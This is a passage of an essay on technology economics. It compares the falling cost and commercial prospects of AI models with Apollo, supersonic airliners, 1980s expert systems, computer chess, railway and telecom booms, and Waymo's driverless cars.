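Apollo started one of the most successful learning curves in history. Each of its guidance computers contained about 5,000 simple microchips of a standard design. According to Haigh, who draws on Paul Ceruzzi's history of computing, this demand cut the price of a chip from about $1,000 to about $20. NASA needed small, reliable electronics and could pay almost anything for them, so it bought chips years before they were competitive for ordinary equipment on the ground.

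Wright's law helps to explain why Apollo did so much for chips and so little for rockets. Making the chips for one computer took about 12 doublings of cumulative production. If each doubling cut the price by 20%, a $1,000 chip would have fallen to about $64 after one computer and to $20 after about 40. The real rate may have been different, but production doubled far more times for chips than for rockets, because NASA bought thousands of chips and only a dozen or so Saturn Vs.

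A government can pay for a technology's most expensive years, but whether it keeps advancing after that depends on whether anyone else wants to buy it. By the time Apollo ended, chipmakers had other customers, but no one besides NASA was buying the Saturn V.

Haigh makes a similar comparison with ARPANET, the government-funded computer network that grew into the internet. By the time Apollo shut down, ARPANET had received less than a thousandth as much money. But people found it useful from the beginning, and its operators kept changing it to suit them. Email became its most popular use, though it had not been part of the case for building the network. The government paid for ARPANET, so its users were not customers in the commercial sense. Continuing use seems to have mattered more than who paid, although private buyers allowed the network to grow far beyond what any government would have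 funded.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

For a fixed level of performance, AI has become cheaper much faster than rockets or solar panels did. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year.

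*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026), reports that in January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

The decline in costs may be slowing. Costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% after two years, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish news report on the study. Even the slower rate cuts costs nearly fivefold a year. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on tests without improving them as much at real work, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*.

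*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell somewhat more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. It also estimated how much each cause contributed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so sellers cannot charge much more for one than it costs to run. Price falls among those models should therefore reflect technical progress, while any extra fall among closed models suggests that their owners are accepting smaller profits. The paper estimated that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year and that hardware became about 30% cheaper. Competition accounted for most of the remaining fall in prices.

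This differs from the process Wright described, in which factories improve by making more units. A developer does not automatically find a better algorithm by answering more questions, and most of the improvement comes from research. Customers help by funding some of that research and by being ready to leave for a cheaper rival.

Prices across the whole market have fallen less than these figures suggest. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines about 21,000 list prices with thousands of benchmark scores to build a price index adjusted for model capability. The prices are per token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. In the central estimate, all of the decline came in 2025.

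| Study | What it tracks | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 92% cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | 80% to 90% cheaper |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 40% cheaper |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model over time | 7% cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the best model on a test | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

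These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves far more than one who keeps the same model. Developers rarely cut a model's price once it is on sale. In Zhu's data, the big price drops came in months when new models arrived. Similarly, most of the savings in the launch business went to customers who changed rockets.

The price per token can also mislead, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhu therefore tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen. The evidence was too thin to show much either way, so it does not refute the thirteenfold estimate. It applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

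Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a test became three to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Only five to seven models per test held the record during their study, so the rate is very uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per question.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that people who extrapolate AI progress overlook the rising cost of running the models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length has grown exponentially, but over seven years the models also became about 4,000 times larger and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the cost keeps growing like this, a model might be able to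 do a month's work but be too expensive to use.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replies that the bills have grown because models now do longer tasks. A job that takes a person a day should cost more than one that takes a minute. For the longest tasks that models complete successfully half the time, it estimates that they cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share has not risen. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is becoming too expensive for its customers. But the 3% leaves out what an employer would pay someone to check which tasks the model got wrong.

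### Do buyers pay extra for the best model?

Buyers can save a lot by settling for a weaker model. In September 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, according to a price list in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). GLM 5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost 15 cents and 50 cents. For a job with three times as much input as output, Opus 5 was about 42 times as expensive.

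Many buyers keep paying for expensive AI models even when cheaper ones are available. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Companies kept using expensive models for important tasks, while hobbyists and routine software moved to cheap ones. Some very cheap models attracted so much new use that total consumption rose sharply. Overall, though, price had little effect on how much people used a model.

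That last finding is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because expensive models also tend to be better. If two models sell equally well at different prices, buyers may be paying for quality, and the figures do not show what would happen if the better one raised its price. OpenRouter's users can also switch unusually easily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that the service can route a request to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest, and lets developers name a second model in case the first fails. A bank that has spent months testing one model would find it harder to switch.

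Zhu's prices suggest that the premium for quality has shrunk. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the 13 months to February 2025, but only about 1.9 times as much in the 13 months to July 2026. Treating errors in the test scores more cautiously gives smaller premiums, but they also fall by nearly half in logarithmic terms. Buyers may have become less willing to pay for quality, or competition may have forced developers to charge less for quality that buyers still value. Either way, developers have a smaller premium to help fund their next model.

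Better models can still earn more by making new uses possible. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each potential customer has a minimum quality below which they will not pay. A law firm, for example, might pay for a model that misreads one contract in a thousand but not for one that misreads one in ten. Under this assumption, a frontier developer earns its premium from customers whose minimum its model has only just met, because those with easier work, such as sorting mail, can switch to something cheaper. Frontier revenue therefore depends on finding valuable tasks that the previous model could not do.

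Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers will still pay for expensive models. Even its mid-priced Sonnet 5 cost 13 to 20 times as much as GLM 5.3 Flash, yet the company's established customers were spending far more than a year earlier. But there are limits to what Anthropic can charge. In September it released Opus 5.5 at a price 20% below that of Opus 5, although it says the new model matches its more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

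Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than people think, because the leaders' prices are also falling at every level of performance. Tom's Hardware, in *The price of AI is crashing*, doubts that the leaders can make large profits from an advantage that lasts only weeks or months. Tabarrok is right that the leaders can compete on price, but lower prices will pay for research only if usage grows faster than prices fall.

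If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to 13 a year, it halves every three to five months. In about one and a half to two and a half years, a model as good as Opus 5 would then cost as little as GLM 5.3 Flash does now. A developer that stopped improving its models could keep serving customers, but it would lose most of its premium in that time. This gives each leading developer a strong reason to keep advancing, as long as it can raise the money for the next model before income from the last one shrinks.

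## When has private money failed to keep a technology advancing?

Airliners cross the Atlantic no faster today than in the early jet age, even though Boeing and its rivals have had as much reason as any AI developer to fear losing customers to a better product. Companies have dropped other technologies more suddenly. In the late 1980s, they largely stopped buying the kind of AI then in fashion. IBM retired its chess computer after it beat the world champion. Railways and telecom networks kept operating even though investors in them lost fortunes.

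### Airliners that were fast enough

In *Web Design* (2014), a talk on the site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski goes through the speeds of airliners decade by decade.

| Airliner | Decade | Speed (km per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 | 1920s | 170 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1930s | 333 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1940s | 480 |
| Boeing 707 | 1950s | nearly 1,000 |
| Boeing 787 | 2010s | about 900 |

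Speeds rose about sixfold in roughly 30 years. At that pace, airliners would have flown at more than 20,000 kilometers an hour by the time Cegłowski gave his talk, close to the speed of a satellite.

In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over passenger travel. Its most ambitious engineers worked on the 2707, which was meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, while a less favored team built the 747 as a stopgap. Boeing gave the 747 its hump to make freight easier to load, because it assumed the plane would soon lose its passengers to supersonic aircraft.

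Engineers knew how to build faster planes. The SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at three times the speed of sound for decades. Cegłowski thinks airliners stopped getting faster partly because each increase in speed required exotic materials and much more fuel, and partly because supersonic aircraft were noisy and their exhaust damaged the ozone layer. But he thinks the main reason was that very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. His own trip to the conference, from Switzerland to San Francisco, took 11 hours and cost about $1,000. He found it boring and uncomfortable, but good enough.

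Once a trip took less than a day, passengers cared more about the fare than about more speed. Lemire (2015), in *We need to go beyond the web*, a blog post responding to Cegłowski, says that real air fares had halved over the previous few decades, despite higher fuel costs and taxes, and that there were about twice as many flights as in the 1970s. These figures are rough, but the direction is not in doubt. Flying also became safer. Manufacturers kept doing research, and competition between them kept improving the things airlines would pay extra for, which no longer included speed.

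AI could plateau in the same way without any crash or loss of customers. If most buyers found the models capable enough, developers would compete to make them cheaper and more reliable, and capabilities would stay roughly where they were.

Cegłowski used the airliner as a parable about computers, and his forecast shows how hard it is to recognize such a plateau while it is happening. He pointed out that processor speeds had stalled around 2005, when Intel was working on a chip that gave off 150 watts of heat. He said Intel could probably build a much faster processor but would not, because most people had no use for one. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably like that of 2014. This was reasonable for laptops and phones, but he did not foresee that AI developers would want almost unlimited computing power and that chipmakers would earn enormous sums supplying it. Technology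 that is good enough for the uses people have in mind can become inadequate when someone finds a new use. In about 60 years, nobody has found a use for faster airliners that many passengers would pay for.

### Concorde's retreat

Concorde broke the plateau in airliner speed. From January 1976 it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. No airline has offered supersonic flights since it retired in 2003, so passenger flights are now slower than they were then. This was only partly a failure of private money, because Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the aircraft, and only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever flew it, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*. Other airlines could see what passengers would pay for a seat and evidently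 did not think it was enough.

The US government was funding the Boeing 2707 as a rival to Concorde, and the sonic boom turned people against it. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes. The waves pile up into a cone-shaped shock that trails the aircraft and sweeps along the ground, so everyone near the flight path hears a bang like thunder.

In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how much noise from sonic booms people would accept. For six months, aircraft produced eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for broken windows, cracked walls and other damage. The share of residents who said they could live with the noise fell from 91% to 73% during the trial. Congress cut off funding for the American supersonic airliner program in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned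 civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

The ban may now be ending. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal it, and the agency proposed a replacement in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Aircraft could fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure at ground level did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, according to Popular Science, or roughly 18 times the proposed limit. The FAA argues that newer flight techniques can keep the boom from reaching the ground at all. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and a week later the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the old ban as still in force. Congress is also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

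The ban contributed to Concorde's failure by confining the aircraft mostly to ocean routes. A larger market might have spread the cost of development over many more aircraft. But the business was weak even over the Atlantic, where supersonic flight was legal and the trip was long enough for the time saved to matter. Demand there attracted only two airlines. If the FAA repeals the ban, manufacturers will get a fairer test of whether passengers will pay what supersonic flight costs.

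### Expert systems and Lisp machines

AI has already been through one commercial boom and collapse. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. To build one for diagnosing blood infections, a "knowledge engineer" would interview doctors, write their reasoning as if-then rules, test the program on cases, and go back to the doctors whenever it made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the field, believed a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a program to match a professional.

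The system everyone cited was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers to their own specifications, and turning each order into a working set of parts required long review and testing. XCON's first version did the job with 480 rules. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* adds that DEC had first tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%.

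Middlesex University's page puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Thomas Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million from XCON and a related system together. Both figures may be right, since the second covers two systems.

Other companies wanted the same result. IBM, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use, and start-ups sold tools and advice to everyone else. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the 1980s with the present boom, reports typical estimates of around $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. It also cites figures showing that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, though inflation accounts for a small part of the difference.

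Buyers thought they were paying to replace scarce experts, but found they had to hire new ones to look after the software. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. DEC could probably afford this. If each cost $100,000 a year, a generous assumption for the time, the bill was about $6 million, compared with a claimed saving of $40 million. Few other companies had a problem as large and as well suited to rules as DEC's, and the shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

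The programs also became unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, and they could not learn, so somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever the products or the business changed. Senator adds that expert systems often dealt with only a small part of a professional's work. A doctor spends little of the day on diagnosis, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not save much of the doctor's time.

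In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on more than 20 interviews with people from the industry, Phillips (1999) places much of the blame on the vendors. They sold empty "shells", software for building expert systems, to companies that did not know how to use them. Customers had to acquire the specialist knowledge themselves, which was the expensive part. The products also ran poorly alongside customers' existing computers.

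Many expert systems used Lisp, AI researchers' favorite programming language, and several firms, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., made expensive computers designed to run it quickly. They lost to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo Computer, which had a much wider range of customers. Wright's law would predict this result, because a machine that engineers, banks and universities all buy goes through more doublings of output than one that only AI laboratories buy, so its cost falls further. By the late 1980s, customers who still wanted an expert system had no reason to buy a special computer to run it.

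The four best-known expert-system companies, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, have all disappeared as independent businesses. Many of their methods survived under other names in other products. Oracle and other database makers, for example, added rule-based processing to their software. Expert systems were therefore partly a case of plateau, but they had been the frontier of commercial AI, and that frontier did not advance for years.

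Relational databases are a good comparison, as Haigh's column points out. They also began as a bold idea of doubtful practicality, came out of university and industrial laboratories, and reached customers through start-ups. Companies came to need databases for almost everything, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Both technologies had paying customers in the 1980s, but database customers kept buying because the product stayed useful without a team of specialists for each application.

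### One government and many customers

Governments had already cut their funding for AI in the 1970s, for different reasons. In a 1973 report to the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill strongly criticized the country's AI laboratories. The Science Research Council cut their funding, and British AI took about ten years to recover, according to Phillips. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had been a major supporter of AI research, was reducing its funding by the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear military use. It also began to pay for specific projects instead of supporting whole laboratories. American researchers responded by looking for money from industry.

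Historians disagree about how bad this was. Senator describes the mid-1970s as the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. Haigh says it never happened, because the research community grew steadily through the decade. They may be looking at different things, since the number of researchers can rise while one agency cuts its grants, but British laboratories, at least, suffered a real loss.

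The British cuts resemble the end of Apollo because in both cases one funder changed its mind and most of the money disappeared. No single customer could have ended the expert-systems boom that way. But having many customers protects a technology only if they have different reasons to stop buying. Companies in many industries bought the same kind of product, and within a few years they independently found the same faults, including that the rules cost too much to maintain.

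Public money also fed the boom, which Haigh calls a "government-funded AI bubble". In 1981 Japan started its Fifth Generation Project to build intelligent computers, and Feigenbaum warned Americans that they would lose the computer industry unless their government spent heavily too. DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose promised products included self-driving military vehicles. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, around when private customers were losing interest. Public and private spending had reinforced each other during the boom, and both fell when the technology disappointed.

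Today's AI customers have more chances to find out early whether a model works. A company that bought an expert-system shell in 1985 paid for the tool, then spent months filling it with rules before learning whether the result was useful. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, and its established customers have been increasing their spending. Customers may still be disappointed later, but their purchases rest partly on experience with the product.

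### What happened to chess after Deep Blue

IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This repeated the Apollo pattern on a smaller scale, with no government involved. IBM had little or no chess business. It had paid for a public demonstration of what its computers could do, and after the victory it had less to gain and more to lose from another match.

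Computer chess kept advancing. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary PC, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. A free program on a phone can now beat any human player.

Deep Blue had depended on special chips that IBM built for chess. Later programs ran on standard processors, which kept getting faster because people wanted them for games, office software and other uses. Chess programmers got those improvements for almost nothing. They also needed little money, since one person or a few volunteers could write a strong program and test it at home. Others could therefore continue computer chess after IBM retired its machine, whereas no individual or small group of volunteers could have continued the Apollo program.

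Cheap general-purpose computers destroyed the Lisp machine business but kept computer chess advancing. In both cases, people outside the field paid for the hardware to improve. Small AI models can benefit from such outside spending today, but frontier models need so much computing power that volunteers could not take over the work if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped.

### Railways, cables and their second owners

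Investors can also spend too much on something that customers do want. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the telecom boom that ended around 2000 both left more capacity than customers would pay for at the prices investors had counted on. Many investors lost their money. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two large owners of telecom cables, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Their networks stayed in use, as did most of Britain's railways.

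The economist Carlota Perez argues that bubbles, with their "reckless" overbuilding, accompanied the construction of every major infrastructure that a new technology needed. The journalist Daniel Gross makes a similar case in a book on why bubbles are good for the economy. He argues that most investors in infrastructure bubbles do badly, but the infrastructure survives its owners' bankruptcy, and later companies use it with new business plans, lower costs and less debt. *"Bubbles in Society": The Example of the United States Apollo Program* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) summarizes both arguments.

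Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8% to lay a cable, so it owes $80 million a year in interest. The cable earns only $40 million a year after running costs, so the company cannot pay its lenders and goes bankrupt. Another firm then buys the cable for $300 million. For the new owner, the same $40 million is a return of about 13% a year, so it has good reason to keep the cable working and may even cut prices to attract more traffic.

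A new owner can keep a failed venture's technology running only if users will pay more than it costs to operate. They don't have to cover what it cost to build, because the first investors have already lost that money. The new owner also doesn't have to advance the technology. After a bust, it may be years before anyone needs to lay another cable, let alone a better one, so the technology usually plateaus and prices fall.

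Gross's pattern does not hold for every boom. Lisp machines were also expensive equipment, but they lost most of their value because customers could soon buy better computers for less. Railway tracks, by contrast, last for decades, and nothing cheaper replaced them for most of a century. If investment in AI fell, whether anyone bought its data centers would depend partly on how quickly their chips became obsolete.

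### Was Apollo itself a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette, of ETH Zurich, class Apollo as a bubble, along with the railway boom, the internet boom, the Human Genome Project and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. They use the term for any case in which shared enthusiasm leads people to put money and effort into a project, and even risk their lives for it, beyond what a comparison of costs and benefits would justify. This is wider than the financial definition, in which people pay more for an asset because they expect its price to keep rising. They think society needs an occasional bubble because cautious people would rarely take the risks that lead to great innovations.

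If they are right, it matters less that governments paid for Apollo and companies pay for AI, because either could get carried away and then lose interest.

In their account, a small group started the Apollo bubble and others joined in. Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind the Saturn rockets, had long wanted to send people to the Moon. Lyndon Johnson, as vice president, persuaded political leaders one by one, and each new supporter made it easier for the rest to agree. NASA's contracts went to some 20,000 companies, and its administrator made sure Johnson knew how much of the money was spent in cities with high unemployment. Apollo's share of NASA's budget rose from 10% in 1962 to 70% in 1967.

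People also took physical risks. John Stapp, who studied the effects of acceleration on the body, strapped himself to a rocket sled and endured 40 times the force of gravity. Years of such tests broke his bones and permanently damaged his sight. Gus Grissom said in 1965 that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life, and died with two other astronauts in a fire on the launch pad in 1967.

Expectations were also extravagant. Gisler and Sornette write that people generally believed there would be permanent stations on the Moon and Mars by about 2000. Cegłowski mentions that the airline Pan Am took reservations for flights to the Moon and had more than 90,000 names on its waiting list. But Apollo's annual funding fell from nearly $3 billion in 1966 to $600 million in 1972, according to Gisler and Sornette.

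Their evidence about engineers, astronauts and a few politicians is good, but their evidence about the public is weak. They cite polls from 1964 in which 64% to 69% of Americans favored a Moon landing, but most people in Launius's polls thought it wasn't worth the money. Both results could be accurate, since people can favor a landing and still object to its cost.

For later years, though, Gisler and Sornette appear to count everyone who did not ask for cuts as "positive". In the summer of 1965, about a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, 16% wanted to increase it, and about half asked for neither. The paper records this as 66% positive, but opinion this divided does not look like mass over-enthusiasm. Apollo's contractors were cautious too, and most kept up their other businesses so as not to depend on space.

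The budget figures cannot settle the matter, because much of the decline after 1966 was normal for an engineering project. Gisler and Sornette call the enthusiasm excessive because it did not long outlast the first landing. But a customer also stops paying once he has what he ordered, and Kennedy had said on tape that he was paying to win a race. Gisler and Sornette reply that rivalry with the Soviet Union cannot have been the whole explanation because the Cold War outlasted Apollo, but the race to the Moon had ended in July 1969.

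A survey that they report actually supports the simpler explanation. At the end of 1966, the White House asked congressional leaders about NASA and found that they wanted to keep Apollo on schedule and save money on whatever came after it. People in a bubble expect more and more, but these leaders planned to finish Apollo without funding another program like it. The people who controlled the money were mostly not in a bubble, even if the engineers who dreamed of Mars were.

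The thesis is more useful as a warning about private money. Railway investors got carried away at least as badly as Congress did over Apollo, and the expert-systems boom combined public and private enthusiasm. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped to increase public funding, much as Gagarin's flight had, while private start-ups multiplied. Private funding is therefore no evidence that a project's backers have judged its prospects soberly.

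Grouping railways with Apollo hides a large difference in what happened next. After the railway boom, people still needed to travel and ship goods, and what they paid covered the cost of running the trains. After Apollo, NASA had Saturn V rockets left over from cancelled landings. It had already paid to build them, so it was in the same position as a firm that buys a bankrupt railway for almost nothing. But nobody wanted the flights enough to cover even the launch costs, and the rockets ended up in museums.

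## What separates a one-time demonstration from a capability in wide use?

In his 2019 essay on moonshots, Thomas Haigh wrote that Apollo was about doing something "absurdly expensive and difficult once" and then repeating it a few times, rather than doing something useful cheaply and routinely.

Haigh criticized Google's research laboratory X, which called itself a "moonshot factory". Its director, Astro Teller, liked to tell the story of a cargo airship that X abandoned because the first one would have cost $200 million to design and build. Haigh thought this was good advice for developing products but the exact opposite of Apollo, which had a fixed goal and spent whatever it took to reach it.

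His contrast suggests five tests of whether a demonstration can turn into a product in wide use:

1. **Cost per use.** Buyers can afford what each use costs, again and again.
2. **Reliability without experts present.** The product works when its developers are not there to watch it.
3. **Fit with existing work.** Buyers can use it without first rebuilding everything around it.
4. **Legal permission.** The authorities allow it where buyers want it.
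5. **Returning buyers.** People who have tried it pay for it again.

Apollo passed only the fourth test. It cost about $50 billion per landing in 2025 dollars, including development, and needed a large ground staff for every flight. Failing even one test can keep a product from wide use. Concorde flew reliably across the Atlantic but cost too much per seat, and many expert systems were useful only while specialists kept rewriting their rules.

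### From desert races to paid rides

Driverless cars have gone from demonstration to paid service within the last 25 years, so we can see how long each step took. They also began with a government agency that wanted proof that something could be done.

On 13 March 2004, 15 self-driving vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert in a race organized by DARPA, the US military research agency. The first team to finish the 142-mile course in under ten hours would win $1 million. The best vehicle got 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city, where cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 teams finished. DARPA (2014) considers that by then it had achieved its goal of showing that self-driving ground vehicles were feasible.

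After DARPA had its demonstration, some people wanted to continue the work. Dmitri Dolgov, now co-chief executive of Waymo, told the venture capital firm a16z that about a dozen people from the DARPA races started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Google renamed the project Waymo in 2016, and it is now part of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step | What the developers had to solve |
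|---|---|---|---|
| First desert race, no finishers | March 2004 | | |
| Five vehicles finish a desert course | Autumn 2005 | 1.5 years | Finding a way over rough ground |
| Six vehicles finish a course in a mock city | November 2007 | 2 years | Traffic and traffic rules |
| First ride on public roads with no driver | October 2015 | 8 years | Ordinary streets, with nobody to take over |
| Driverless service opens to the public in Phoenix | October 2020 | 5 years | Higher speeds, a large area and rare situations |
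| 50,000 paid rides a week | May 2024 | 3.5 years | Permits, public trust and new cities |
| 500,000 paid rides a week | Spring 2026 | About 2 years | More cars and more cities |

The early steps were quick because the organizers controlled the course. Public roads are less predictable, and Google removed the safeguards one at a time. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one of its cars with a test driver and a police escort in 2012, and in a closed parking lot in 2014, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). On 20 October 2015 he rode alone through the suburbs of Austin, Texas, in what Waymo (2016) calls the first fully self-driven ride. The car's top speed was 25 miles an hour. The ride was still a demonstration, but it was much closer to what a customer might want.

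Waymo needed another five years to sell that ride to the public. It had to move its technology to a full-size minivan that could handle high-speed roads, and in 2017 it began carrying a selected group of passengers around Phoenix. Even in 2020, only 5% to 10% of its rides had nobody at the wheel. On 8 October that year, Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening the driverless service to everyone who used its app, 13 years after DARPA's mock-city contest.

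Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving software team, explains the delay between a demonstration and wide use as a "march of nines" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting to 99.9%. Someone watching a single trip could hardly tell a car that fails on one trip in ten from one that fails on one in 10,000, because both will probably complete it. But someone who commutes twice a day for 250 days a year would have 50 failures a year in the first car and one every 20 years in the second.

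Permission and public trust also took time. In 2023, California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise's majority owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. GM had a working demonstration and some paying riders, but it decided that expanding the business would take too much time and money.

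### How Waymo does on the tests in 2026

Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in less than two years, to 500,000 a week. The company now operates in 15 US cities. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was on track for over one million rides a week by the end of the year.

That target looks ambitious. The newsletter article *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in September, a record but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from other states, where Waymo is newer.

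Waymo is still weak on cost. Alphabet reports its results together with those of several smaller businesses, in a division called Other Bets. According to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. It spent about $6.50 for every dollar of revenue, a far worse ratio than OpenAI's. If Waymo caused the whole loss, it lost roughly $315 per ride. But Alphabet does not separate the cost of rides from the cost of research and expansion into new cities, so a single ride may be much closer to covering its own cost.

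One reason rides are still expensive may be that Waymo's cars often drive empty. In California, nearly 48% of the miles they drove in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41% the quarter before, so each paid mile had to cover the cost of about 1.9 miles of driving. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including that Waymo added cars faster than it gained riders, or that it was sending cars into areas where it planned to open.

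Waymo has mostly passed the reliability test. Its staff helped cars remotely about four times per 100 rides in California. That adds expense, but the service can still run with far fewer people than a taxi company that needs a driver in every car. Waymo says that over 270 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury. The company did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but the differences are large.

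Driverless cars fit easily into existing life because they use ordinary roads and passengers who can hail a taxi by phone have nothing new to learn, but legal permission to operate them is harder to keep. In August, one California agency approved an expansion that covered 18 counties. On 11 November, another banned Waymo from freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone and a fourth tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including three outside the state (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

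This was the second such halt in 2026. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and had reported to federal regulators more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed around the end of July. In July and August, rides in California were only about 9% below their June level, so most people seem to have kept using the service when it was slower. This is only rough evidence of how attached riders are, because the data are counts of rides and we can't tell from them how many riders came back.

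Driverless cars kept improving for more than a decade while Google's search advertisers, rather than passengers, in effect paid for the work. The project started in 2009 and did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. Haigh mentions that in 2015 Alphabet spent about 5% of its revenue on projects outside its main business, and that investors thought even this irresponsible. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets, Alphabet's segment for such projects, still brought in only 0.29% of the company's revenue.

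Google kept funding self-driving cars through the years when it had no customers because it expected to have them later. General Motors expected the same customers but gave up. Waymo has since become less dependent on Alphabet's willingness to wait, having raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. But those investors and lenders are also counting on future rides.

### How long a task can AI do reliably?

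AI passes some of these tests much more easily than driverless cars do. The cost of a given level of performance is falling several-fold a year, and most office work with a chatbot needs no permit. Anthropic's established customers have come back and greatly increased their spending. Reliability is the hardest of the five tests for AI, because a record score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, does not show how often someone has to step in when a model does ordinary work.

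METR's time horizon comes closer. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt each task several times. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often on longer ones, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

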